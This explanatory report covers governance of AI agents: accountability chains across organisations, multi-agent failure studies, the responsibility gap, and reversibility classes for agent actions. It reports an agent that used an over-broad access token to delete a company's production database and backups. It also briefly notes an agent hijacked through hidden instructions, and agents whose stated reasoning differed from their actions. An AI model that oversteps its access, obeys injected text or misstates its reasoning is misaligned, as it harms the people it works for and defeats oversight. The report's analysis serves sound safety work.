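# Governance of agentic AI systems: accountability chains, evaluation and irreversible actions

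## How AI agents transact across organisations

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions that other software carries out. An agent can search a supplier's catalogue, fill in the order form and pay, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Companies and consumers now give agents such tasks, and the other party to a purchase or negotiation is sometimes also an agent, run by a different organisation.

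Governance of agentic AI systems means the rules and technical controls that limit what an agent may do, and the arrangements for deciding who is accountable for its actions. Inside a single company, much of this resembles managing staff and software. It is harder when a transaction involves another company, because neither side can inspect the other's agent, correct the other's records or simply delete an order that the other has already shipped.

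### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a three-step loop in which a model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools and observes the outcome. "Plan" here refers to output that would look like planning if a person had produced it, and does not imply understanding or intent.

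A language model produces only text, and a surrounding program, called the harness, turns that text into action. When the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, such as a part number and a quantity, the harness sends the request to the right piece of outside software and returns the answer to the model as new input. Each request is known as a tool call. The harness runs a tool call that pays an invoice in the same way as one that reads a file, unless someone has configured it to treat them differently. Because the harness runs every tool call, it is the natural place for a checkpoint where actions wait for approval.

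In an ordinary automated workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand, and a colleague can review them. An agent's deployer, the organisation that configures it and puts it to work, knows the task, the tools and the limits in advance, but learns which steps the agent took only from the trace, the ordered record of its inputs, messages and tool calls. This matters more because agents are inconsistent. Reid and colleagues note that language models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, and react to small changes in the wording of an instruction. An agent that places the right order nine times out of ten is capable of the task, but few finance departments would accept that error rate.

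Persistent memory and delegation make the loop more useful but its results harder to trace. A model works only from the text it is given, so the deployer adds software that saves notes in one session and loads them in later ones. A supplier's claim about delivery times, stored by the agent in March, can then influence a purchase in June, after everyone has forgotten where the claim came from. With delegation, an agent starts other agents, often called sub-agents, and gives each a part of the task. Coding agents already do this routinely, with several sub-agents working in parallel. Each sub-agent runs its own loop on its own context and receives only as much of the original instruction as the parent agent passes on.

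The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, gives agents a common way to find and use outside tools and data sources. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different vendors find one another, exchange messages and hand over tasks.

### How much of this is in production

Agents already buy things with real money, though they account for very little of total trade. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which uses data from the fraud-prevention company Forter's own network of merchants, reports that agent orders in the days around Black Friday 2026 were 197 times the level of the previous year's peak season. The average agent order over the season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. About a fifth of agent orders in the week of 23 November used a commerce protocol, a standard format for checkout between an agent and a shop. The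 rest presumably used checkout pages designed for people.

Forter's multiple of 197 is hard to interpret without the starting point, which was evidently tiny. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe's total payments over the same period of 2025 were $40 billion, so the agents' share was around 0.05%. Forter and Stripe cover different merchants and count different things, but their figures are both consistent with use growing very fast from almost nothing.

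Trade between businesses has gone further in some respects. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate supplier deals with binding terms, as PYMNTS reported in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Walmart's software, supplied by Pactum, bargains within limits that Walmart sets. Reid and colleagues point out, however, that a human still negotiates for the supplier. The same is largely true of freight, where HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates with carriers for operators such as DHL. These systems are close to having an agent on both sides of a deal, but they are not there yet.

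Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that designed coordination between agents was rare even within one company. Most agents either helped staff with work that someone could check, or dealt with customers under tight restrictions. Consumers don't need a company's internal approval to use an agent, and their agents have started to turn up as users of companies' customer-service systems. Dealings between agents may well become common this way before many companies have planned for them. Payment networks are preparing for this. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets a cardholder authorise an agent to make purchases and lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made them.

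### A purchase of server hardware

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which such a deal goes wrong. A company that needs server hardware deploys a procurement agent in an online marketplace, where each supplier has a seller's agent that can negotiate and close a sale. The company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. During that time, someone at the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the access-management system. Because the procurement agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes the deal at a price above the corrected limit, and the seller's agent has no reason to object.

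The scenario ends with the deal and the marketplace's dispute process. A real purchase also involves a payment provider, which settles the order, and the developers of the models that the buyer's and seller's agents run on. The buyer and seller may well be customers of the same developer without knowing it, since most companies choose from a short list of commercial models.

### What accountability means

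Who should answer for the overspend depends on what "answer for" means. The most useful definition here comes from public administration. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, court, auditor or professional body. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences may be informal, such as a damaged reputation. They need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

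Bovens's idea of accountability is narrower than the everyday one and excludes transparency and control, which companies often offer in its place. A deployer that publishes its agents' logs is transparent, but Bovens would not call it accountable unless a particular body examines the logs and can demand an explanation. A spending cap is a form of control because it directs an agent's behaviour in advance without requiring anyone to justify anything, whereas accountability works mainly after the fact.

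Bovens was writing about European officials, and one part of his definition fits AI agents badly. An agent can explain fluently why it bought the servers, but it cannot be the actor in his sense because consequences do not affect it. Reid and colleagues observe that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to an agent. They conclude that each agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions and for the limits on them, and that party has to be a person or an organisation.

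Accountability also differs from causation. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who counts establishing facts and assigning causality as one part of accountability, alongside judging conduct and sanctioning it. For example, the model developer helped cause the server purchase, since there would have been no agent without the model, but may owe the seller no explanation. A head of procurement may also have to explain a limit that somebody else entered.

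Legal liability is narrower still, concerning whether the law requires a party to compensate a loss or bear a penalty. Courts are one of at least five kinds of forum that Bovens distinguishes. The employee who entered $20,000 may have to answer to a manager without owing the seller anything. Conversely, the buyer might have to pay for the servers even if nobody on its staff was to blame.

In a parliamentary system, Bovens explains, power passes down from voters to representatives, then to ministers and civil servants, and accounts pass back up. Everyone in the middle is a forum for those below and an actor before those above. A company's internal hierarchy works in much the same way. Between companies the chain is messier, because contracts and platform terms run sideways. For the server purchase it looks roughly like this:

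| Link | Part in the purchase | Who can demand an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Employee at the buyer | Sets and later corrects the spending limit | The buyer's management |
| Buyer (principal and deployer) | Configures the procurement agent and receives the servers | The seller under the contract, the marketplace under its terms |
| Procurement agent and any sub-agents | Negotiate and commit to the price | Nobody directly; the buyer answers for them |
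| Seller (principal and deployer) | Configures its own agent and ships the goods | The buyer under the contract, the marketplace under its terms |
| Seller's agent | Negotiates and accepts the order | Nobody directly; the seller answers for it |
| Marketplace operator | Sets the terms of participation and handles disputes | Participants under those terms, regulators |
| Payment provider | Settles the purchase | Its customers, financial regulators |
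| Model developers | Supply the models on which the two agents run | Their own customers, regulators in some jurisdictions |

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. In the server case, each company is both principal and deployer. But when a consumer uses a shopping agent that a technology company configures and runs, for example, the consumer is the principal and the company is the deployer.

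### Three tiers of common governance

How well an accountability chain holds depends a good deal on which rules the parties share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The Australian AI Safety Institute released the study in August 2026 as its first publication.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. If a company's procurement agent passes a request to its budgeting agent, the company can read both agents' traces, change either agent's permissions and shut both down. It trusts the agents because it knows where they came from.

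Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents but accept a common set of rules. They may negotiate the rules among themselves, as partners in a fraud-detection scheme might, or accept the terms of a single mediating party. In the server purchase, the marketplace is the mediating party and writes the terms, while the buyer and seller have opposing interests in the price. Neither company can inspect or halt the other's agent, so both depend on the marketplace to do so, within the powers its terms give it.

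Open environments have no common authority. An agent that contacts an unknown seller on the public internet may be unable to tell which company runs the seller's agent, or whether it is dealing with an agent at all. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to assume that any such counterparty may be hostile. A deployer can then restrict its agent to a narrow set of harmless actions, or rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation, most of which are still immature.

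The tier depends on where a company chooses to deploy its agent, and greater capability alone does not change it. But a deployment can move to another tier without anyone at the buyer deciding that it should. If the seller's agent sends the procurement agent a link to an outside service and the procurement agent follows it, the negotiation has left the marketplace and its rules. The security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated something similar with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, which opened a new chat channel to an attacker after reading material that contained hidden instructions. Reid and colleagues built their scheme from published research and conversations with firms, so it is better at showing who can act in each setting than how often each setting goes wrong.

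### Four practices under strain

Reid and colleagues single out four practices that come under strain when agents interact, and more so when they belong to different organisations.

Attribution means establishing which agents and principals caused an outcome. With one agent, this mostly requires good records. With several, an investigator may have to reconstruct the sequence of events afterwards, and some outcomes have no single faulty step because they arise from the interaction itself. Authorisation means ensuring that an agent acts only within the powers its principal has granted. Delegation complicates this because a sub-agent should normally receive only part of its parent's authority, and somebody has to withdraw that authority when the task is over. In the server purchase, the buyer had changed the agent's authorisation, but the agent was still working from the old one.

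After an event, attribution helps a forum (Bovens's term for the body an actor must answer to) find the right actor, and authorisation gives it a standard to judge by. Oversight and evaluation mostly take place earlier and belong more to what Bovens calls control.

Oversight requires that the people responsible for an agent can see what it is doing, understand it and step in. This gets harder as the number of agents grows, because there are more messages and actions to follow, and two agents can agree a price before anyone has read the notification. Evaluation means checking that a system is fit for its purpose, both before deployment and for as long as it runs. The buyer can test its procurement agent against simulated sellers that it builds itself, but it cannot test against the seller's real agent unless the seller or the marketplace agrees to a joint test.

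## Why responsibility is hard to assign when agents delegate to other agents

In the server purchase, one procurement agent did all the negotiating for the buyer. Suppose it had asked a price-comparison agent run by another company for offers, then passed the best one to a third agent for payment. If the wrong servers arrived, the buyer would have to work out which agent made the mistake, who ran that agent, and whether any person could have noticed. There are several ways a chain like this can leave no one answerable.

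### Agents chosen at run time

When a company appoints a subcontractor, someone usually signs an agreement. But an agent can pick another agent in the middle of a task, and its deployer learns of the choice from the trace afterwards, if at all. Suppose one company's procurement agent sends a request to another company's comparison agent. The employee who configured the procurement agent allowed it to look for offers but never considered that comparison agent, whose deployer accepted a request from an agent it knew nothing about. If the procurement agent found the comparison agent through a directory, the operator that ranked the listings may have influenced the choice more than either company did.

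Authority also gets harder to check as requests pass between agents. Reid and colleagues observe that an agent tends to treat another agent's request as authorized, even if nobody has checked it against the principal's instructions. This can lead to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate powers for someone who has no right to them. For example, the payment agent might pay an invoice just because the comparison agent forwarded it.

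In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this general difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson argued that individual officials can still answer for what they contributed. That requires finding out what each of them did, which is often the hard part with agents because each has only part of the context and there may be no single record of the whole task.

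### Information lost in handoffs

Reid and colleagues give an example in which a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent a summary in ordinary prose, but leaves out the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with assumptions that are usually right, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Neither agent passed on anything false. If the chatbot had sent a structured form, the booking agent would have found two empty fields and asked about them. A company can impose such a form on all its agents, but two companies would have to agree on one.

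The best-known evidence on such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which studied seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The latest version covers 1,642 traces and sorts the failures into 14 types. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. About 32% of the labelled failures were "inter-agent misalignment", which includes withholding information, failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task and taking actions that don't match the agent's stated reasoning. The "one in three" figure in the Gradient Institute study comes from this category, so it doesn't measure lost information alone.

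The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, all now well behind the frontier. Their failure rates are a poor guide to current agents, though the types of failure may be a better one. The types also seem to depend on the system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), a follow-up that Cemri co-wrote, derives a separate list of failure types for each system from its own traces.

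### Errors that nobody downstream corrects

A later agent can in principle catch an earlier one's mistake. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how often this happens. In the pipeline, a planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the problem after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model (the paper gives both 3.5 and 4 as its version) on 673 multiple-choice questions about programming, logic and school-exam subjects.

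As planner, GPT-4o got 40% of the exam questions wrong on its first answer, compared with 7% for Gemini. Across all eight pipelines, Barrak's figures imply 901 planner errors and about 692 wrong final answers, so the executor and critic together reduced errors by just under a quarter on net. Most of the planner's errors survived both agents, even though the critic's only job was to look for them.

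Barrak also reports that structured handoffs raised accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the handoffs probably explain little of that gain. It comes from a pipeline of three Claude agents, whose accuracy on the programming questions rose from 61% to 98%. In the structured version, the planner was already right 96% of the time before handing anything over. A change in the prompt or the answer format seems a more likely cause.

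The study's rule for assigning blame is also debatable. A wrong final answer counts against the earliest agent whose mistake survived, so a critic that reads a wrong answer and approves it gets no blame. Many organisations would want to hold the critic responsible too. Barrak acknowledges that applying the rule requires the correct answer, which is not always available when a system is running.

More recent tests suggest that better models have not removed the problem. *OrchestraBench* (2026) inserts five kinds of failure into a chain of arithmetic steps run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a tool broke, the agent recovered fully by doing the calculation itself. It never recovered from contaminated context, conflicting results or acting too early, and those errors reached every later step. Retrying did not help, which is unsurprising because the fault was still in the prompt. The test shows how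 an agent handles bad input but provides little evidence of how often bad input occurs.

The largest newer study concerns debates, in which several agents answer the same question and revise their answers after reading one another's. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. About 91% of the successful debates also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups. The big difference was in how often agents recovered from mistakes. They stuck to a wrong reading of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions.

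These were open-weight models debating benchmark questions, not delegating tasks, so the findings may not apply to delegation chains. Still, if successful runs also contain many errors, knowing who made the first one doesn't settle who should answer for the outcome. It may matter more who was supposed to catch the error, and in many chains nobody has that job. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, so investigators can't count on being alerted. It also reports that automated judges disagree about the cause, which makes failure attribution hard to automate.

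### Outcomes that no agent got wrong

In some cases there is no error to find. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking millions of dollars for a textbook on fly genetics. The first seller's software set its price just below the second's, and the second seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Both programs were simple and did what their owners had specified. Each rule was sensible enough alone, but together they raised both prices by about a quarter each round, to a peak of more than $23 million. Language-model agents can produce similar loops even when nobody has written down the rules they follow.

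Errors are even harder to define when agents work for different principals. Cemri and colleagues count withheld information as a failure, which makes sense when all the agents work for the same company. But a seller's agent that keeps its lowest acceptable price to itself is serving the seller well. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures between agents with different principals and private information, and finds that some acts are faithful to one principal and a failure for another. Other failures on its list have no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' scheme. Someone investigating a bad deal therefore has to ask whose instructions the agent was supposed to follow before deciding that it malfunctioned.

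### The person nominally in charge

Most organisations would make a manager responsible for their agents' actions, but a manager who approves several hundred agent purchases a day can't examine each one, and may not be able to see what a supplier's agent did at all.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for what they can predict and control, and nobody, including the manufacturer, can fully predict what a learning machine will do. On Matthias's account, nobody therefore meets the conditions for responsibility. This differs from the problem of many hands, where several people might be responsible and it is unclear how much each contributed.

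In practice, somebody usually gets blamed even when responsibility is unclear. Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 work on the moral crumple zone describes how the blame falls on the nearest human operator, who often had little control over the automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact and protects the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a situation they had little preparation for. A purchasing manager whose name is on the approvals is in a similar position, because the manager appears answerable for what the chain of agents did but is the wrong person to hold responsible.

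Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object to the word "autonomous" because they think it lets companies treat a system's independence as an explanation. An agent that deletes a company's live systems could do so only because one person designed its permissions and another authorised its deployment. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody made a relevant decision, but it is less useful in the case of the manager, who may not have designed or authorised anything.

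### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the responsibility gap into a theorem. They model people and AI agents as points in a network, with an arrow wherever one participant's output can influence another's state or actions. A causal model then specifies how everyone's actions jointly produce outcomes. For each type of outcome, an accountability scheme gives every participant a share of responsibility between 0 and 1. A legitimate scheme has to meet four conditions:

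- Attributability: anyone with a share must have had some causal effect on the outcome.
- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share may exceed the probability of the outcome given their own action and what they knew at the time.
- Non-vacuity: at least one participant's share must reach a fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The model describes an agent's autonomy along four dimensions, but the theorem uses only two. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent does something its supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is how independent the agent's beliefs are of the supervisor's, from 0 (fully determined by human input) to 1 (unrelated). Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two, so an agent with values of 0.3 and 0.85 scores 0.255. The product follows from their assumption that each agent mixes a policy aligned with its supervisor and an autonomous policy,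 and that executive autonomy is the weight on the autonomous policy.

The theorem applies to feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent, such as when a physician reviews an agent's recommendation and the agent adapts to the review. Let n be the number of participants in the smallest such loop, and let a be the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in these loops. If a is greater than 1 − 1/n, no scheme can meet all four conditions. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the accountability horizon.

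The proof relies on a lemma about foresight. Some outcomes depend only on the participants in the loop, so attributability rules out assigning a share of responsibility to anyone else. By the lemma, no participant can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − a, because part of some agent's behaviour is hidden from everyone. The foreseeability bound then limits each share to 1 − a, so n participants can carry at most n(1 − a) in total, and completeness fails when that total is below 1.

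In one worked example, the smallest loop in a trading system has three participants, so the threshold for the autonomy score a is about 0.667. When a is 0.621, the participants can carry 3 × 0.379, or about 1.14, which is just above the 1 needed to cover all the responsibility. If a rises to 0.7, they can carry only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audits don't help in this model because they don't change what the participants could foresee. Greater transparency can help, but only by lowering epistemic autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the autonomy scores are invented and that the simulations of 3,000 random networks check only the model's internal consistency.

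Larger loops are easier to govern, although Thompson worried that they would be harder. The threshold rises from 0.5 for two participants to 0.9 for ten because each additional participant can carry a little more.

### Which premises an organisation could reject

The lemma looks like the weakest step. A manager who can't predict which supplier an agent will choose can still foresee that a few of the next thousand purchases will go badly. For fully autonomous agents, the lemma would set the probability of the outcome at zero, which can't be right for something that happens. A related bound in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's baseline probability, but the lemma leaves it out. The theorem therefore seems unproven for outcomes that are likely anyway.

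The foreseeability bound has the opposite problem for rare outcomes, where it is too strict even without any autonomy. If a company knowingly runs a 1% risk of losing a customer's data, and then loses it, the company can bear only 1% of the responsibility under the bound. Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that a legitimate scheme always exists below the threshold assumes that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 1, which won't be true for most accidents.

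An organisation could reject the bound and make the principal answerable for everything its agents do, foreseeable or not. The principal's share is then 1, which satisfies both completeness and non-vacuity. Some legal doctrines already work roughly this way. The bound rests on the moral idea that people shouldn't answer for what they could not have known. That idea is much more persuasive for an employee who may be dismissed than for a company that can insure itself or decline to deploy the agent.

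Attributability does not rule out holding the deployer responsible. Participants outside the loop have no causal effect in the model, but the model takes the agents and their connections as given, so it omits the decision to deploy them. When that decision is included, the deployer clearly had an effect on the outcome. Medsker and Virmani's objection is essentially the same point.

Completeness is also open to question. If an organisation accepts that only half the responsibility has an owner, the threshold for a loop of three rises from 0.67 to 0.83. Shares could also add up to more than 1, as they effectively do when a court holds each of several defendants liable for the whole of a loss. Bovens defines accountability as an obligation to explain oneself to a forum, which doesn't involve shares, and two companies can each owe a full explanation of the same purchase. Tibebu and Shemtaga concede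 that the impossibility no longer holds if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

Even in a system below the threshold, some responsibility can fall to no person, because the model also assigns shares to software. One of the paper's examples is a hospital system with a value of 0.175, far below its threshold, in which two AI agents and one physician form a loop. Under the model, the physician can carry at most 0.825 of the responsibility for the loop's outcomes. The rest must go to the agents, so the hospital would pass the test with nobody to answer for that share. The theorem is probably most useful as a reminder that feedback between agents and their reviewers makes responsibility harder to trace. A deployer can reduce this feedback by preventing agents from adapting to a reviewer's responses within the same round of decisions.

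### Accountability boundaries that stay in place

*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) offers a reason to expect less disruption. It separates the interface boundary, where a user starts a task and software routes it to suppliers, from the accountability boundary, where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off are located. Agents move the interface boundary by making it cheap to assemble a service from many companies' components, but the accountability boundary can stay where it was.

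Hydari and Muzaffar expect companies to offer work as a component that any agent can call when the output is easy to verify and responsibility can pass to another organisation by contract or professional practice. If either condition fails, they expect one organisation to keep control of the evidence and the sign-off. A firm might sell document extraction as a component but keep audit sign-off in-house. In the server purchase, outside agents could search and compare, while the buyer would keep control of the final commitment.

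The theory is plausible, since customers who need someone to stand behind a result will presumably pay for it. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate it with five fields, including procurement, but don't test it on data. The theory also leaves open whether the person who signs can check what they are signing. If verification is expensive, a company may keep the sign-off and skip most of the checking, which is how moral crumple zones arise.

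They also identify a problem they call rule debt, which builds up unnoticed. A company usually keeps its decision rules in managed systems, where they have an owner, a version history and tests. When employees write rules into an agent's instructions, such as when to escalate a claim or how to rank suppliers, the rules lose all of that, but the company remains responsible for the results. The outdated spending limit in the server purchase was a similar problem.

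### Agents that give and demand accounts

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) instead proposes that agents themselves take part in accountability relationships. Such an agent would work out what it must account for, keep the necessary information, and demand accounts from other agents. The paper divides the accountability process into information, questioning and judgement, much as Bovens's definition does.

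Agents could plausibly handle the first two phases. A procurement agent could ask the comparison agent why it recommended an offer, probe the answer, and refuse to proceed without a good one, all faster than any human reviewer could. Judgement is harder, because sanctions do not deter a language model. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it is accountable for, but this may be true only of agents designed to maximise a reward.

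Some remedies work without deterrence. An agent can correct a booking, or adopt a new procedure to avoid repeating a mistake, whether or not it cares about the outcome. Compensation has to come from someone with money, so that duty falls to the principal. An agent's explanation of its actions is best treated as a lead to check against the trace, because Cemri and colleagues recorded failures in which agents' stated reasoning did not match what they then did.

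## What makes an agent's action irreversible

Whether an action is irreversible depends on what it changed, what recovery tools exist and who has the authority to use them. The name of the action, such as "book" or "delete", is not enough to tell. For example, an agent can correct a wrong booking only if the hotel still accepts changes. The hotel may accept them on Monday and refuse on Friday, or accept them from the travel agency that made the booking but not from the guest. For governance, it is therefore most useful to define irreversibility relative to one party. An action is irreversible for a principal if that principal cannot use its own authority and recovery tools to restore what the action changed.

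### The PocketOS deletion

According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live production database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was supposed to be working in a separate test environment. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had also deleted the storage volume's backups.

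Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account, far more than the work required. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API, the interface for other software, took effect immediately. The agent used the API, so PocketOS had no way to get its data back.

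Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway's first messages suggested recovery was impossible, but on 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab confirms this. Railway keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The restored data probably came from these copies, though Abdelwahab doesn't say so explicitly.

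Another Railway customer had lost a database through the same API on 13 April and asked for any snapshot that might exist. A Railway employee replied in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If Railway's off-site copies cover every customer, the deletion was permanent only in the sense that the customer could not reverse it. Railway may have responded differently to PocketOS for a technical reason, or partly because Crane's post had spread widely on social media.

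Railway (2026) has since given API deletions the same 48-hour window, so if the same agent, unchanged, made exactly the same request today, the customer could undo it.

### Internal state and the state of the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) examines what happens when a user changes their instructions partway through an agent's task. It distinguishes the agent's epistemic state from the world state. The epistemic state is the text the agent is working from, including the information it has gathered. The world state is whatever the agent's actions have changed outside that text. The harness can always restore an earlier epistemic state by cutting the text off at that point, but whether an earlier world state can be restored depends on the actions the agent has taken.

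Cutting the current text can't always roll back an agent with persistent memory, because it doesn't delete notes saved for later sessions or remove what a sub-agent has already received. Rolling back the agent without its environment, or the reverse, is also risky. For example, if the harness returns an agent to a point before it paid an invoice but the payment isn't reversed, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again.

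Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world state:

- Idempotent (I): the action leaves the world unchanged, such as reading a file or searching a database.
- Reversible (R): a second action undoes the first exactly, such as deleting a file the agent has just created.
- Compensable (K): no exact undo exists, but a later action leads to an acceptable result, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee or sending a correction after an email.
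- Irreversible (X): no compensation exists, or it would cost too much. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

The scheme borrows from 1980s database research, which broke long transactions into steps and paired each step with a compensating one. The paper's formula for the idempotent class, that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, is a poor match for its description of the class. Deleting a file also fits the formula, so the description is the more reliable guide.

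The paper derives its Irreversibility Cost Principle from these classes. The principle covers cases where an agent has already done something that conflicts with the user's new instructions. If the action was idempotent, the conflict has no cost, and if it was reversible, fixing it takes one undo. A compensable action has a cost that no algorithm can avoid, and after an irreversible one the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. The principle follows directly from the definitions, so it is not really a finding about agents. It is still useful in practice because it implies that a better model won't help, since no amount of planning can recall a delivered email. A deployer has to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel, or arrange the task so that the irreversible steps come last.

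### The reversibility ratio

The reversibility ratio, written ρ, is meant to tell a deployer in advance how hard a task will be to change once it is under way. For a task T it is

ρ(T) = (number of available tools in class I or R) ÷ (number of available tools).

A procurement agent with nine tools for searching and drafting and one for paying has a ratio ρ of 0.9. The ratio is easy to calculate, but it counts tools, not how often the agent uses them or how much damage they can do. Giving the same agent ten more search tools would raise its ratio to 0.95 without making any payment easier to recover. Zhai and colleagues also claim that a run of n actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n that are compensable or irreversible. This holds if the agent uses its tools equally often, but agents don't. At a ratio of 0.9, a run of 41 actions should include at least four that are compensable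 or irreversible, but an agent that searches 40 times and pays once has taken only one.

The experiments give the ratio less support than the paper suggests. Zhai and colleagues ran 1,008 simulated tasks, such as planning an event, with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent and ratios of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They compared an agent that had to undo conflicting work with one that knew about the change from the start, and a separate copy of the same model scored the results from 1 to 5. In the paper's text, the gap between the two agents' scores is 0.19 points at a ratio of 1.0 and 0.87 at 0.25, as the theory would predict. But the paper's results table lists scores of 3.36 and 2.92 at 0.25, a gap of only 0.44. In the table, the gap peaks at 0.77 when the ratio is 0.75, then shrinks as the ratio falls further.

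The design of the test probably explains this. The change of instructions always came just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, and always contradicted it. So at every ratio below 1.0, the agent had about one action to put right, however many risky tools it still had. The results show that having something to compensate for is worse than having nothing, but they can't show that a ratio of 0.25 is worse than one of 0.75. All the tools were also simulated, so no real hotel could refuse a cancellation.

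### Five classes that depend on who can undo

The four classes leave out who can undo an action, which mattered most at PocketOS. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) build this into their definitions. A principal can restore the exact earlier state only if there is a complete record of it, the principal can already write it back without anyone else's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change might meet only the first requirement.

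Waghmare and Sufi rate each tool call on a scale from R0 to R4, with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act:

| Class | When it applies | Example from their ratings | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Committing a change in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
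| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No one can recall the consequence or compensate for it | Delivering content to outsiders | Never act without authorisation |

The class assumes that a call works as requested, so it doesn't cover malfunctions. A call with several effects is rated by its worst effect. An unfamiliar tool goes into R4 until someone has rated it. A deployer can lower a tool's rating by giving a reason, such as that a copy of the file is saved before each edit. If the copy fails, the higher rating applies again. Ratings for disclosure can't be lowered this way. A message that has reached an outsider stays in R4 even if the sender can delete it, because deleting it doesn't remove what people have learned from it.

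On this scale, the PocketOS deletion was R4 as far as PocketOS could tell at the time, but in hindsight it was R3 because another company restored the data. A deployer rating a tool in advance often has to guess what a supplier could and would do in an emergency, so R4 is the safer rating.

### The registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Most of the tools only read. Among the 203 that change something, 57% are in the top class and only 15% are restorable. If R0 and R1 are treated as equivalent to Zhai and colleagues' first two classes, the whole registry has a reversibility ratio of 0.68. This ratio is based on the tools available and doesn't measure how often agents use them.

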